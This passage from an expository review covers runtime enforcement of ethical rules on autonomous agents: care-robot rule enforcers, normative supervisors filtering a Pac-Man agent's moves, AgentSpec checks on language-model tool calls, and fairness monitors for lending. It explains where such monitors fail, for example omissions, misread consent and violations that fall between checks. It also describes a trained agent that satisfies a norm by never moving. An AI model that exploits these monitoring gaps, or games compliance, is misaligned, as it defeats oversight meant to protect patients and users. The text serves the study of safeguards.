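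The enforcer was also fast. The order arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the rest was spent passing and processing messages. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference in an exercise session, but it might matter for a robot arm moving near someone's face.

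To test larger rule sets, the team generated 110 synthetic models with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The time to evaluate a model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07). This growth is unlikely to matter soon, because the largest published rule set that the team used for comparison has 39 rules, and synthetic models of about that size took 15 milliseconds.

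The 750 matches are good evidence that the enforcer follows its rules as the team interpreted them, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same interpretation. For example, a random case with the same details as that of the woman with the sore knee counts as a success if the robot shows her the next exercise.

Rule S1, about starting a session, shows how such a test could miss an error. When the patient is ready, the robot greets them and begins. If they care about privacy, it closes the door first. If the room is also too warm, it asks for permission to keep the door open, unless "permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, the rule has the robot ask for permission only after somebody has already asked, so the patient could wait in a warm room for a session that never starts.

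Deleting the word "not" solves the problem and makes S1 fit the two follow-up rules for patients who agree and patients who refuse. The mistake may well appear only in the published table, but if it were in both the model and the expected answers, the enforcer would still have scored 750 out of 750.

The team interviewed four outside academic experts about the rules. The experts generally found the rules clear and correct, and suggested improvements. Three of them helped to revise S1 and its follow-up rules. They disagreed about the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as simply a legal requirement.

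All four interviewees worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. None was a patient, nurse or dietitian, although Townsend and colleagues regard users and carers as central to the process. A nurse might have asked what happens to someone who finishes the exercises in pain.

The team also simulated the conditions in the tests, so that errors in the robot's sensors would not affect the results. The 750 cases therefore provide no evidence about whether a robot would notice that somebody is in pain. Even when the sensors work, a condition can cause the enforcer to make a mistake. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firefighting drone that sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, to avoid blasting them with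 noise. A temperature above 35 °C cancels this duty because the rule treats such heat as evidence of a fire, so a hot enough summer afternoon would cancel it even if there were no fire.

The random tests also simulated the robot's actions. The enforcer issued the expected orders, but no patient was present to respond to them. The tests therefore don't fully support De Sanctis and colleagues' conclusion that the enforcer always brought the system back to the ethics-respectful region.

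The team also demonstrated rule S2 on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which showed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. The prototype did not yet support timed obligations, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest in S2 or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient. The demonstration makes it plausible that engineers can connect such an enforcer to a care robot, but gives little evidence about how the robot would behave over weeks with patients.

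### Building the rules into the program

SLEEC@run.time runs outside the robot's main program and sends it commands. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) presents CO-SLEEC, which puts the rules inside the program. In context-oriented programming, a function can have several versions, and the current context determines which one runs. CO-SLEEC implements each rule as a function. The basic version carries out the default obligation, and each exception has its own version in a "layer" that the program can switch on and off.

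With the curtain rule, it works like this:

1. The developer writes one version that opens the curtains, one that refuses and explains why, and one that warns the user and then opens them.
2. A component listens for changes in context. When the user undresses, it has the program re-evaluate the rule.
3. The program activates the layer for "undressed". Nothing visible happens yet.
4. When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the program runs the version in the active layer, so the robot refuses and explains.

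The ethical response is therefore part of the task, and no outside order has to replace the robot's plan. This could avoid the clash between S2 and an emergency call, at least within a single task. But the developer has to write a version for every exception, and the rule covers only the function it belongs to. If a separate morning routine opens the curtains through different code, the robot could expose somebody who is undressed, because the function containing the rule would not run.

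Casadei and colleagues also describe the active exception as the last one whose condition holds, while their formula requires all the earlier conditions to hold too. Their version of the curtain rule includes a warning, so the difference now affects the robot's behaviour. If the user is dressed but distressed, a robot following the formula would open the curtains without the warning that the description requires first. This discrepancy is minor, but an implementation of S2 that followed the formula would again ignore the sore knee. The paper presents a design for robots that use the common ROS software framework and reports no tests.

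### Agents that check themselves

SLEEC rules constrain a robot's actions, but a robot that learns may acquire a bad goal long before acting on it. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) proposes that agents written in a logic language check their own goals and plans as well as their actions. She argues that verification before deployment is not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that other agents can join and leave at any time.

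Her first mechanism checks each action just before the agent performs it. The programmer can write "solve" and "solve_not" rules for an action, which the agent may then perform only if the solve rule succeeds and the solve_not rule does not. The rules can take into account the agent's context and role. In Costantini's example, somebody faces a suspected criminal. A player in a video game may shoot, except perhaps when small children are watching. In real life, an ordinary citizen may shout or call the police, while a police officer may make an arrest and, in extreme cases, shoot.

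The second mechanism checks behaviour over time. Each constraint specifies whether a condition must hold always, never or eventually within some interval, how often the agent should check it, and what to do if the constraint is violated. One example requires an office to stay between 19 and 21 °C from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The agent checks the temperature every ten minutes and, if it is outside this range, corrects it using the cheapest energy source available.

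A violation can occur between two checks without the agent noticing. Costantini suggests checking more often or setting a more cautious limit. For example, an agent that checks a water tank every ten minutes and can use up to 2 litres a minute could use 20 litres between checks. If the tank must never hold less than 10 litres, the constraint has to set the limit at 30 litres. A safety margin works for quantities that change gradually, but to prevent a single harmful action, such as handing over the wrong pill, the agent has to check before it acts.

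The same kind of constraint can apply to goals. Costantini wants an agent to drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user has not approved. An enforcer like SLEEC@run.time could not do this as it stands, because its rules refer to the robot's circumstances, not its goals. But Costantini's constraint appears to contain a mistake similar to the one in S1. It uses "always" where it should use "never", so it requires the agent to always have an unapproved goal. The repair runs when the condition fails, so an agent that followed the constraint literally would drop the goals that people had approved.

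Costantini leaves the definition of "ethical" to the designer and lets the agent learn part of it from examples. Learning could help the agent adapt to a new household, but it is risky when the agent checks itself. If bad examples teach it that ignoring a confused patient's complaints is acceptable, it may ignore them and still pass its own check. An enforcer with fixed rules would still apply its original standard, although that standard might be out of date.

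## Checking the actions of learned policies and language-model agents

An agent that learns has no written rules of conduct to inspect. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a function that returns an action for every state of the world. In Q-learning, a common version, the program learns a number Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. It then picks the action with the highest number.

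Designers can penalise harmful actions during training, but then the ethics exist only as an influence on the policy's learned numbers. The policy contains no explicit rule, such as "do not wake the residents", that an engineer could delete or amend. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that every change to the norms therefore requires retraining from scratch. The new policy may also differ in unrelated ways, so tests of the old one provide only weak evidence about it, as with a retrained classifier.

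Researchers have tried two remedies: building explicit norms into the calculation that produces the policy, or leaving the policy unchanged and checking each of its actions from outside.

### Moral limits on the optimisation

The example in Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, is a self-driving car that has to cross a city quickly without endangering people. They model the city as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Here the rewards reflect travel time. An ordinary planner looks for the policy π with the highest expected value V. Theirs solves this problem instead:

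maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

The moral principle ρ is a constraint that a whole policy either satisfies or violates, so no amount of saved time can make up for a danger to pedestrians. If designers put safety into the reward instead, enough saved time could outweigh that danger.

To solve the problem, the program treats the policy as a table of unknowns. Each unknown is the expected number of times that the car takes a given action in a given state, with later occasions counting for less. Travel time and the paper's three moral principles are all linear in these unknowns, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the fastest policy that satisfies the principle. Each principle is a simplified version of an ethical theory:

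- **Divine command theory.** The policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state, such as driving above the speed limit.
- **Prima facie duties.** Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics.** In each state, the car may do only what a moral exemplar has done there.

Svegliato and colleagues also measure the "price of morality", the largest loss the constraint causes in any state compared with the unconstrained policy. On three simulated journeys, this price was between 15% and 20% for a ban on speeding. It was 94% on one journey when the vehicle followed an exemplar who avoided highways and crowded places. If no policy satisfies the principle, the solver finds no solution, so designers learn before deployment that the task and the principle are incompatible.

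In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts implemented the same moral requirements twice, once by changing the rewards and once by a new method, defining duties and a tolerance. Every policy from the new method met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed. Most policies made by changing the rewards were either too dangerous or needlessly slow. The new method also took the experts less time, an average of 24 minutes against 45. But the results might have favoured it less with other requirements, because one requirement limited certain kinds of driving to "at most once in expectation", which a tolerance expresses directly and a reward function does not.

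The three principles react differently when the city changes. Suppose that the tolerance allows one neglected duty per journey, and that driving at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic neglects one duty. Each road in the simulations has a 20% chance of heavy traffic, so a car that always drives at normal speed on five roads neglects 5 × 0.2 = 1 duty on average. If a new school raises the chance to 40%, the average becomes 2, and the same policy breaks the limit. A ban on driving at normal speed in heavy traffic would be less affected, because the car sees the traffic before it chooses a speed and slows down however often the street is busy. A car that follows exemplars has no approved action on a newly built road until somebody demonstrates one.

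Engineers can correct the model or the principle and solve again. The principle stays readable, which is a clear advantage over penalties trained into a policy. However, the solver needs the probability of every transition, and people often use learning because nobody can supply these probabilities.

### A supervisor outside the policy

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues placed a "normative supervisor" between a trained agent's view of the world and its choice of action. The agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man, eating pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander. Colliding with a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version, taken from earlier research, forbids eating ghosts, so the norm conflicts with the score that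 the agent has learned to maximise.

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, illustrates such norms with a traffic regulation. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. The logic has three kinds of rule for this:

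- A strict rule has no exceptions. Turning right always counts as proceeding.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. At a red light, do not proceed.
- A defeater blocks a defeasible rule without establishing the opposite. A safe right turn escapes the prohibition, but nobody is obliged to turn right.

If two rules conflict, designers can also declare one stronger. To derive an obligation, the theorem prover looks for an applicable rule that supports it, then checks that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the rule set, so it is practical to run the check before every move.

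Before each move in the game, the supervisor does the following:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and which of the five actions are available (north, south, east, west or stop).
2. It translates these into facts and adds rules that connect the norm to the actions. If a scared ghost is within one step of the square to the north, moving north counts as eating the ghost.
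3. The theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes them, and the policy picks the best of the rest.

Step 2 is deliberately cautious. A ghost's next move is unknown, so the supervisor forbids any move that might end with Pac-Man eating the ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that this filter returns either a set of compliant actions or nothing. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it still holds after retraining. It also allows the norms to change during a game, which distinguishes the supervisor from a "shield", a related safety device that engineers compute from a fixed specification before the agent starts.

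### When every action breaks a norm

If Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts, any move may end with him eating one, and the filter returns nothing. The supervisor then scores every action:

score = norms applied − norms defeated

To find the score of moving north, it adds "moving north is obligatory" to the facts and counts how many norms this agrees with and how many it overrides. It passes the action with the highest score to the agent, or lets the policy choose if several tie. The 2022 paper traces the idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

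Counting violations works in a game with one norm, but it could go badly wrong in a home. Suppose one action leaves somebody injured, which breaks one norm, and the alternative is to enter a bedroom without knocking and wake a neighbour, which breaks two. If nothing else affects the score, the supervisor chooses the first action. ETHAN, the system for uncrewed aircraft, avoided this by comparing the most serious violations first and counting only to break ties.

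Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor in a way that allows such a ranking. In answer set programming (ASP), the programmer describes a problem with rules, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them. The solver may break a "weak constraint", but doing so adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level, and so on. If injury were on a higher level than privacy, no number of privacy violations could outweigh an injury. Weights within a level add up, so designers can also make three small duties together as important as one large one.

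Hatschka and colleagues developed the method on standard puzzles about norms. In one, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The second part is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when somebody has broken another obligation. It differs from an exception because even a white fence violates the first obligation. Care robots would need many norms like this. For example, a robot should stay out of an occupied bathroom, but if it has to go in, it should announce itself.

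### What happened in the games

The first tests of the supervisor used batches of 100 games. With a "hungry" policy that had learned to eat scared ghosts, Pac-Man ate 170 of them in 100 games without the supervisor and none with it, which the team described as full compliance. For the 2022 paper, they trained the agent on 250 games, tested it on 1,000, and found violations. Hatschka and colleagues used the same numbers of training and test games for their version.

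| Hungry policy, 1,000 games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Original supervisor, vegan norm | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Answer-set version, vegan norm | 91.2% | 1,217 | 31 |

The supervisor prevented nearly all the violations without making Pac-Man lose more often. The lower score was unavoidable, because the most he can score without eating ghosts is 1,370. In one game under the original supervisor he scored 1,708, so he must have eaten at least two ghosts.

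The answer-set version was also faster, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds against 10.1. Its lead of 12 ghosts could easily be chance. Hatschka and colleagues also compared the two on a "vegetarian" norm, which protects only the blue ghost. The vegan comparison is more reliable, because the vegetarian figures they give for the original supervisor match those from its earlier 100-game test.

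They also tested a norm that changes during play. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. In 1,000 games he ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. The program took no longer than it did with the simpler norm.

The original supervisor records the state of the game whenever a violation occurs, so engineers can see what went wrong. Some violations occurred when ghosts had trapped Pac-Man. Others occurred when he reached a power pellet and a ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when he chose his move, so the rule about scared ghosts did not apply until he had eaten the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical.

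The team used these reports to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might have no compliant option, and added a norm to keep him away from them. In the vegetarian game, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one in 100 games to none, and the share of games won fell from 94% to 87%. This shows how developers can use a log to revise an agent's norms, but a difference of one ghost is hardly evidence that the new norm worked.

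The violation count depends on the policy as well as the supervisor. Under the same supervisor and the same vegan norm, a "safe" policy, which had learned to avoid all ghosts, ate 20 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for the hungry policy. The proof about the filter still holds after retraining, but engineers have to measure again how often the new policy gets into situations where the filter has no compliant action to offer.

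### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

Svegliato and colleagues criticise ethical governors as "myopic" for considering only the next action, and the supervisor has the same weakness. Neufeld gives the example of a vehicle that learns only at the gate that it may not cross private land. It has to turn back, whereas a driver who knew the rule would have chosen another road at the start.

To fix this, he also uses the supervisor during training. The agent learns one set of numbers for its score and another for its violations. Whenever it takes an action that the theorem prover finds forbidden, it receives a penalty in the second set. He proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. For example, doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty, so their order stays the same. Designers therefore do not have to decide how many points to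 deduct for killing a ghost, provided that the learning method gives compliance enough priority over the score.

Neufeld tried this in a tiny maze with one ghost, training the agents on 9,000 games and testing them on 1,000. Two learning methods produced identical results.

| Tiny maze, 1,000 games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no supervisor | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
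| Training on verdicts, no supervisor | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Training on verdicts, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Used alone, the supervisor stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the policy had learned to rely on actions it could no longer take. Training alone left many violations. Combining the two produced the best play and only one violation, when Pac-Man again reached the ghost and the power pellet at the same time.

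In the full-sized maze the differences were smaller. Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts with the new training alone, 43 with the supervisor alone and 21 with both. One of the two learning methods, which put compliance strictly first, was unusable there because Pac-Man learned to stay at his starting point, where he could not break the norm, much as a delivery robot satisfies passive safety by staying still.

In another test, the two remedies handled a change of norms differently. Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. With the supervisor and an ordinary policy, Pac-Man ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The agent trained on verdicts ate 18 blue and 17 orange, as if it had no such permission. It represented the maze by a few features, one of which was the number of nearby ghosts of either colour, so retraining could not teach it to treat the two ghosts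 differently. After Neufeld split that feature in two, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

A care robot could fail in the same way. If its learned policy registers only that "a relative" is present, it cannot learn to share news with the daughter but not the son. Engineers would have to redesign the robot's inputs to accommodate the person's new wish.

The training method also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. A robot that must stay out of the bathroom receives the same penalty whether it enters silently or with an announcement, so it has no reason to learn to announce itself. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses such obligations, along with exceptions and obligations over time, by training agents to minimise the penalties for violations. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated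 Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) refines the training techniques that use the supervisor.

### Rules for tool calls

Many newer agents use a language model to decide what to do. The model reads a request, plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, which may send an email, run code or make a payment. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and a company can replace the model without changing the rest of the product. But a tool call is a structured command that passes through ordinary software, so a program can inspect it before it takes effect.

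*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing such checks. Each rule has three parts:

- a trigger, such as the agent being about to make a payment;
- one or more conditions, such as the amount being above a limit;
- an enforcement, such as asking the user to confirm.

Suppose that the limit is £200 and the agent tries to pay a plumber £450. The payment triggers the rule, the condition is true, and the program asks the user before any money moves. If the company replaces the language model, the same rule applies to the new model's payments. The paper presents AgentSpec as the first systematic framework for enforcing customisable safety constraints on language-model agents at runtime. Its implementation covers robots, self-driving vehicles and agents that execute code.

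Users can understand such a rule without knowing anything about the model, and engineers can test it separately. But enforcement can still depend on the model, because AgentSpec can also respond by having the agent re-examine what it has done, which leaves the decision to a learned component. Asking the user instead avoids this only if the user reads the question.

Rules triggered by a tool call cannot detect omissions, and neither can a governor that can only veto plans. If a care agent should alert a nurse but never tries to, there is no call to inspect. A rule requiring the alert needs a trigger outside the agent, such as a fall sensor, and a clock to determine when the alert is overdue.

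*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for turning norms into requirements for AI agents, gives the example of a robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of a fall. A verification tool checked a model of a design in which the robot gave too much priority to its current task, and found a counterexample. The robot was fetching ingredients for dinner when somebody fell. By the time it had abandoned the ingredients, asked for the person's assent and made the call, more than four minutes had passed.

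Calinescu and colleagues recommend both labelling training data to show whether each situation complies with the rules and using separate "guardrails" to constrain the agent during operation. Because the guardrails are separate, engineers could update them when an emergency protocol changes, without fully retraining the agent. This fits the Pac-Man results, but in the agenda they report no comparable experiment with a language-model agent.

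### Deciding whether a rule applies

The £200 limit works because every payment contains an amount. Most ethical rules depend on conditions that don't appear in the tool call, such as whether somebody has consented or is in distress. The checker has to infer these from what people say and do, usually with another learned component.

The robot in the agenda shows how this happens. Its developers wanted to respect people's autonomy, which no sensor can measure, so they chose assent as a proxy and linked it to speech recognition. Their rule required the robot to call emergency support after a fall unless the person did not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. A solver found that the robot would never call support for an unconscious person, who cannot assent.

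This was a very useful fault to find, and finding it required no real fall. The repaired rule prohibits the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To find out whether they are responsive, the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning perception to check for a reply. The repair therefore depends on a new learned judgement. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for a reply, it will conclude that the person is responsive and has not assented, and will not make the call.

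The agenda's description of the guardrail omits the repair. It says the guardrail blocks the call unless the person assents or a more important rule applies, such as the one about smoke alarms. A robot built to that description would again fail to call for help when the person is unconscious. The corrected rule also shortens the prohibition to one minute, to avoid a conflict with the smoke-alarm rule. After that minute, it doesn't stop the robot from calling against the person's wishes.

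Written replies are no easier to interpret than spoken ones. "I suppose so", "ask my daughter" and "fine, whatever" might each be consent, depending on who writes it and what came before. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 times for permission to share health data, and people agree 900 times and refuse 100 times. A classifier that is right 95% of the time in both groups will misread 5 refusals as consent and 45 agreements as refusals. If the rule is "share only with consent", the agent will share data against somebody's wishes five times, and the checker will log no violations. If a rule depends on three such judgements, each independently right 95% of the time, all three will be right only 86% of the time (0.95³).

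Some unclear cases also have no cautious choice. The Pac-Man supervisor could forbid every move that might harm a ghost, because doing so only lowered the score. An agent that shares data can similarly treat an unclear answer as a refusal. But the dressing robot opens the curtains on an undressed user only if the user is in severe distress. When it can't tell whether the user is that distressed, neither action is safe, because opening the curtains may expose someone for no reason and keeping them closed may ignore someone who badly needs them open.

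Designers can avoid some of these judgements by asking the user for a definite answer. For example, a user could press a button to share one set of data with one person, and the checker would only have to look up the record. This seems the best option when people have time to answer and can understand the question. It is less suitable after a fall, and the record can go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent is an ongoing process that may need renewal over days or weeks, while agents make decisions in fractions of a second. An agent could therefore consult a consent record thousands of times after the person has changed their mind.

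When a check must rely on a learned judgement, it makes sense to keep that judgement separate from the model that acts. If one language model both proposes to share a user's data and decides whether the user has consented, a single misreading can lead it to make a wrong proposal and then approve it. A separate classifier can misread the same sentence, but engineers can test it on its own and keep it unchanged when they replace the agent's model. To test it, they would need conversations in which people have marked whether the user consented, and those people may disagree about an answer like "I suppose so".

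## Monitoring fairness as populations and decisions change

A learned component that judges whether somebody has consented or needs help may work better for some groups than for others. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which serve native English speakers significantly better than non-native speakers. If dissatisfied non-native speakers stop using them, the makers have even less of their speech to train on, and the gap may widen.

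Unfairness between groups is a difference in rates. An assistant mishears everybody sometimes, so one misheard request doesn't show that it is unfair. An ordinary monitor looks for a point where the trace breaks a formula, but here there may be no such point, so a fairness monitor has to estimate a quantity from many events and state how uncertain the estimate is.

One simple quantity is the difference in acceptance rates between two groups, A and B, known as demographic parity:

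gap = P(accept | A) − P(accept | B)

If a bank accepts 62% of applicants from A and 50% from B, the gap is 0.12. A gap of zero counts as fair.

### From decisions to an interval

The monitor counts how many people from each group have applied and how many the bank has accepted. It then needs to know how far the observed rates might be from the true probabilities. If n decisions are independent and have the same acceptance probability, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed rate lies within ε of that probability with confidence at least 1 − δ, where

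ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the observed gap is 0.12 and the monitor must provide 95% confidence overall. Splitting the remaining 5% chance of error equally between the two groups gives δ = 0.025 for each, so ln(2/δ) is about 4.38.

With 500 decisions per group, ε is √(4.38/1,000) = 0.066. Both rates could be off by this much in opposite directions, so the half-width for the gap is about 0.13 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, but this does not show that the bank is fair, because the sample is also compatible with a gap of 0.25. With 1,000 decisions per group, the half-width falls to about 0.09 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero.

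Henzinger and colleagues combine the groups this way for simplicity, but point out that a tighter interval is possible. The errors for the two groups are independent, so they are unlikely to be at their worst together. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gap gives half-widths of 0.086 and 0.061, so 500 decisions per group are enough to exclude zero. Both calculations are valid, so engineers should choose one before they see the data.

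### Reporting after every decision

The 95% confidence level applies to a single interval, computed at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that reports after every decision produces thousands of intervals, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with each new interval.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish "pointwise sound" monitors, which are right with 95% probability at any given moment, from "uniformly sound" monitors, which have a 95% probability of never being wrong. They prove that a pointwise sound monitor tracking a fair coin forever is certain to be wrong at some point, so a regulator who acted on such a monitor's first alarm would eventually accuse every fair bank.

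One way to get the stronger guarantee is to spread the 5% over all future moments, giving the t-th decision a share proportional to 1/t², so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. A newer method groups the moments into stretches of geometrically increasing length and gives each stretch a share. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula based on the newer method. The half-widths for the bank come out as follows:

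| Type of interval | 500 decisions per group | 1,000 decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| One report, groups combined simply | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| One report, interval for the gap itself | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Report after every decision | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Even with 1,000 decisions per group, the interval again includes zero. If the observed gap stayed at 0.12, the monitor would need about 2,800 decisions per group to exclude zero, compared with about 610 for a single report combined in the simple way. The newer method is no better than the 1/t² method on a run this short, but its intervals are about 17% narrower at a million decisions per group.

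### Decisions that depend on one another

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent decisions. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption by modelling the bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the present state. A state might be "applicant from group A with credit score 3". They call fairness in this setting "static" because the chain's probabilities stay fixed, although the monitor is not given them.

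A monitor that observes every state needs few further assumptions. When some details are hidden, such as the credit scores, it also needs a rough estimate of the chain's mixing time, which is how long the starting state continues to affect the chain's behaviour. The system must also be assumed to have run long enough to reach a steady state.

Cano and colleagues show why the mixing time matters. Suppose a system uses one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time, and rarely switches between them. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But a monitor designed for a single fixed coin might see hundreds of tosses from the first coin and report a bias with high confidence.

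For a property of single events, the 2025 paper's formula gives a pointwise interval 3√τ times as wide as Hoeffding's, where τ is the bound on the mixing time. With a bound of 4, the interval is six times as wide, and the monitor needs 36 times as many observations for the same precision. If the real mixing time is longer than the bound, the intervals may be too narrow, and the monitor's output will not show this.

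The team tested the method on a simulated bank with 171 hidden states. The monitor took an average of 47 microseconds to update its estimate of the gap in acceptance rates, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. The experiments used only pointwise intervals.

The paper also defines fairness for the run that actually happens. A system could pick one of the two coins at random on its first day and use it forever. Averaged over all possible runs, heads and tails would be equally likely. But in each run one side would come up 90% of the time, and the people subject to the system experience only one run, so the balance across runs wouldn't help them.

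### When decisions change the population

A bank's loans also affect the people it will assess later. In the 2023 paper, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by one point and a default lowers it by one. The monitor tracks the difference between the average scores of two groups. This difference changes as the bank lends, so old observations no longer describe the current population.

The monitor can still use them if it knows how much each event shifts the average. Henzinger and colleagues call this rule the change function. In a group of N people, a repayment normally raises the average by 1/N and a default lowers it by 1/N. For each group, the monitor does the following:

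1. It takes each observed score and subtracts all the changes that came before it. The result is an estimate of the group's original average.
2. It averages these estimates.
3. It adds back the total change so far.

Suppose a group has 10 members, and three of them apply with scores of 6, 4 and 5. The first two repay their loans before the third applies, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. The corrected scores are 6, 3.9 and 4.8, which average 4.9. Adding back the total rise of 0.2 gives a current estimate of 5.1, whereas the average of the uncorrected scores is 5.0.

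The method requires no assumptions about how the bank decides or who will repay. But the monitor needs each applicant's group and score, the decision, and whether the person repaid, and it needs the right change function. If the function is wrong, more data will not correct the error. For example, suppose a group of 1,000 people has 500 defaults, spread evenly over the observations, and each default lowers the borrower's score by two points. A monitor set to subtract only one point will overestimate the group's average by about a quarter of a point, while its interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value.

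In the lending simulations, the monitor's output matched the true gap at every point, and an update took 3 microseconds on average. The team compared a policy that only maximised the bank's reward with one that also gave people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups. The reward-maximising policy became fairer in the long run than the other, as earlier research had also found. The team explains that a well-meant policy can backfire because it may grant more loans to people in the disadvantaged group who cannot repay, and their defaults then lower the group's average score.

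A second simulation modelled a program that divides limited attention among locations where incidents occur, as a child-protection service might. Incidents become rarer at locations that receive attention and more frequent at those that receive none. The team tested 5 locations with 6 units of attention and 10 locations with 10 units, under three policies. The monitor compared the chance of discovering an incident at two of the locations and took 28 microseconds per update. A care robot that divides its time among patients would raise a similar question.

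In both simulations, the population followed the change function that the designers had given the monitor, so the tests don't show how well the monitor works when that function is wrong.

### Outcomes and underlying biases

The observed gap of 0.12 is a fact about past decisions, and nobody needs a confidence interval to establish it. The interval is about the probabilities behind those decisions. Cano and colleagues separate the two using coin tosses, where heads stands for acceptance and a coin's bias is its probability of landing heads. The bias may change between tosses, and the monitor normally sees only the results. They define three measures:

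- outcome fairness is the share of tosses that landed heads;
- bias fairness is the average bias of the coins so far;
- current fairness is the bias of the latest coin.

Suppose a coin's bias towards heads is 0.8 for 50 tosses and 0.2 for the next 50, and 52 of the 100 tosses land heads. Outcome fairness is 0.52 and bias fairness is 0.5, both close to the ideal of one half. Current fairness is only 0.2, so someone who applies now has a one in five chance of acceptance. Engineers can compare two groups by using a separate coin for each and calculating the difference.

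What a monitor can estimate depends on what it may assume about how the bias changes:

| How the bias changes | What the monitor needs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In any way at all | The outcomes | Outcome fairness so far, exactly |
| It stays fixed | The outcomes | All three measures, now and in future |
| As a Markov chain with visible states | The outcomes and which coin is in use | All three measures, now and a limited number of steps ahead |
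| As a Markov chain with hidden states | A bound on the mixing time | Long-run values |
| By a known amount after each outcome | The change function | Current fairness and bias fairness so far |

A monitor cannot predict a system's long-run behaviour without making assumptions about the system. A coin that has landed tails a million times might always land tails, or it might land heads on every toss from now on. Similarly, a bank's past decisions cannot show how fair it will be in the long run, because it could change its policy tomorrow.

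### Correcting the decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) adds an enforcer between the classifier and the final decision, rather than only measuring the gap. Unlike the enforcers for explicit rules, which check what the system owes each person, a fairness shield has to keep the observed gap within a limit, such as 0.10, at the end of a batch of decisions.

For each applicant, the shield sees the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of reversing it. It works out its strategy in advance, starting from the end of the batch:

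1. After the last decision, the future cost is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not.
2. One decision earlier, the shield considers every kind of applicant who might come next. It compares the future cost of following the recommendation with the future cost of reversing it plus the price of the reversal, and chooses the cheaper option.
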